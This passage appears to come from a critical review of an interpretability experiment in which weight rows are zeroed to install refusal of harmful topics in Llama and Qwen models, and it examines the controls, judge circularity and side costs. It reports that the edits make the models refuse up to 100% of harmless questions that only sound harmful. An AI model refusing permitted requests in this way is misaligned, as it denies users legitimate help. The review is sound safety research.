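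The random edits probably did more damage to the model, which makes the comparison less fair. LRP's selection avoids rows that the model needs for ordinary language, and random selection doesn't. In related tests that didn't match the random rows to LRP's layers, zeroing 2% of rows at random raised perplexity to 32, compared with 13 for LRP's edits on hate and crime. In the base version of the model, zeroing 10% at random raised it to tens of thousands. The widest gap in the table, on medical prompts, is therefore among the least informative, because the control's refusal rate of 0.3% may only reflect a model too damaged to write a sentence, let alone a refusal.

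A fairer control would draw random rows under the same language penalty. The mean-activation edits partly serve this purpose, since they left perplexity at 13 without raising refusal. Zeroing rows that matter little for language modelling is therefore not enough to make the model refuse.

### Different rows, similar refusals

LRP and integrated gradients both increased refusal, but they selected mostly different rows. In all four models and on all five topics, the Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was 3% to 6%, so each list shared 6% to 11% of its rows with the other, compared with about 1% for random lists.

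Changing the method altered the list more than changing the topic did. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's lists for hate and crime overlapped by 44.5%, while the LRP and integrated gradients lists for hate overlapped by only 4.9%.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, because many different sets of rows are each sufficient to install it. They don't claim that any one set is necessary or unique. The experiment doesn't support calling either list "the refusal mechanism".

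The two edits could be more similar than the low overlap suggests. If LRP picks a neuron's gate row and integrated gradients picks the same neuron's up row, both edits silence that neuron but share no row. Counting neurons instead of rows would show how often this happens.

"Redundant" can also be misleading here, because removing either set of rows was often enough to stop the model from complying, so neither set could fully replace the other. The two methods may be interrupting the same computation at different stages. The locations of the rows in Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation: 44% of LRP's top rows for hate are in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those from integrated gradients are in the first third. The experiment does establish that there are several ways to push the model into refusing.

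The better method depended on the model. In the two smaller Llama models, integrated gradients produced more refusals than LRP on nine of ten combinations of model and topic. On adult content in the 1B model, the refusal rate was 80.6% with integrated gradients and 41.4% with LRP. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, each method won five of the ten combinations. Some of these wins were too small to matter, such as 66.6% against 66.2% on medical prompts in Qwen, and one required a looser limit on refusals of harmless prompts. Eswar and colleagues suggest that the better method is the one whose high-scoring rows lie where the model computes refusal. They worked out this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other models.

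### What the edits cost

The matched harmless prompts made the edits look more selective than they were. Eswar and colleagues also used OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless questions that sound harmful. The next table gives refusal rates on both sets and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B refused about 30% of the OR-Bench-Hard questions and solved 51% of the arithmetic problems.

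| Topic and method | Share of rows zeroed | Harmful prompts refused | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, LRP | 2% | 82.4% | 0.4% | 78% | 29% |
| Hate, integrated gradients | 0.5% | 84.4% | 1.6% | 81% | 24% |
| Crime, LRP | 2% | 90.8% | 0.8% | 88% | 19% |
| Crime, integrated gradients | 0.5% | 83.8% | 8.0% | 66% | 17% |
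| Medical, LRP | 10% | 74.2% | 2.8% | 62% | 0% |
| Medical, integrated gradients | 1% | 57.6% | 9.0% | 64% | 18% |
| Legal, LRP | 10% | 48.0% | 4.2% | 68% | 0% |
| Legal, integrated gradients | 1% | 54.0% | 9.6% | 64% | 6% |

After LRP's edit for crime, the model refused fewer than 1% of the matched harmless prompts but 88% of the harmless questions that sound harmful. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding edit raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 60% to 100%. The edits seem to make the models refuse whatever resembles a harmful request. A researcher who tested only on clearly harmless prompts would miss this.

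Arithmetic accuracy fell by 22 to 34 percentage points on hate and crime, and increased refusal doesn't explain all of the loss. The mean-activation edits lowered accuracy by 21 to 38 points without increasing refusal, so zeroing thousands of rows can do this much harm by itself.

The medical and legal edits were worse. LRP's edits raised perplexity to 40 and 50 and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68% to 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. Eswar and colleagues attribute this damage to the number of rows these topics require, not to the method. However, integrated gradients produced more refusals than LRP on legal prompts with a tenth as many rows, and perplexity stayed at 13. The method therefore mattered, because it determined how many rows had to be removed. Even the smaller edit left arithmetic accuracy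 at only 6%.

### Refusal wording in the score and in the judge

The experiment is partly circular because the method chooses rows by their effect on the opening words of a refusal, and the classifier used to score the answers also responds to refusal wording. A model that had only learned to begin with "Unfortunately" might therefore count as refusing even if it went on to help.

The classifier reads the whole answer, up to 200 tokens. Qi and colleagues found that answers that begin as refusals usually remain refusals, but they studied intact models, and a model with thousands of rows removed may behave differently.

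Eswar and colleagues reply that the edits also worked on *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a set of unsafe requests in many narrow categories, with ten requests in each. The edited Llama 3.1 8B refused 76% to 98% of the requests about hate and crime. Eswar and colleagues argue that a model that had only learned the surface form of refusals would be unlikely to do so well across 45 categories that were not used to choose the rows.

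This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the benchmark supplied new requests but the same classifier judged the answers, so a misleading opening could fool it again. The categories may not be entirely new either. The unedited 3B Llama model has a starting rate of 20% for medical matters and 100% for legal matters, which suggests that each edit was tested only on requests about its own topic. Lee and colleagues also generated one of their sets of harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench's categories.

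Eswar and colleagues also zeroed randomly chosen rows, after which Llama 3.1 8B refused 78% of the SORRY-Bench requests about hate and 84% of those about crime. The rate for crime was higher than the 76% for integrated gradients and almost as high as the 86% for LRP. A high refusal rate on SORRY-Bench is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the right rows.

Eswar and colleagues accept that the definitive check would be a "template-diverse judge", one that doesn't depend on a few stock phrasings. Xie and colleagues had already set a suitable standard, which counts an answer as compliance if it opens with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" but then gives substantial help. They collected more than 7,000 human judgements and found that fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters could agree with people over 80% of the time, taking about ten seconds to judge a model's answers to the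 whole benchmark. Judging the edited models this way would be a quick and direct test of the circularity.

### Does sorting by gradient always find something?

Another objection is that the result was almost guaranteed. Among more than a million rows, some will strongly affect any target, and a gradient-based score ranks those rows highest. Zeroing thousands of the highest-ranked rows could change how often a model refuses even if it has no distinct mechanism for refusal.

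The layer-matched controls address only part of this objection. They show that removing random rows from the same layers doesn't have the same effect. But those rows weren't chosen for their influence, so the controls can't show whether removing the top rows in a gradient-based ranking for an unrelated target would also have made the model refuse.

Effects that the ranking didn't directly select for are better evidence. Eswar and colleagues computed the scores at a single token position on 64 pairs of prompts, yet the edits changed whole answers to new prompts. The models also kept answering most of the matched harmless prompts, whereas editing rows that were merely influential might have increased refusal on harmful and harmless prompts alike. The results on OR-Bench-Hard limit this argument, because they show that the edits' effect depends more on how harmful a request sounds than on whether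 it is harmful.

Eswar and colleagues could run a more direct control by keeping the gradients but shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels before subtracting the percentiles, then zeroing the same number of rows under the same language penalty. If the model refused just as often as with the correct labels, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts would have contributed nothing to the ranking.
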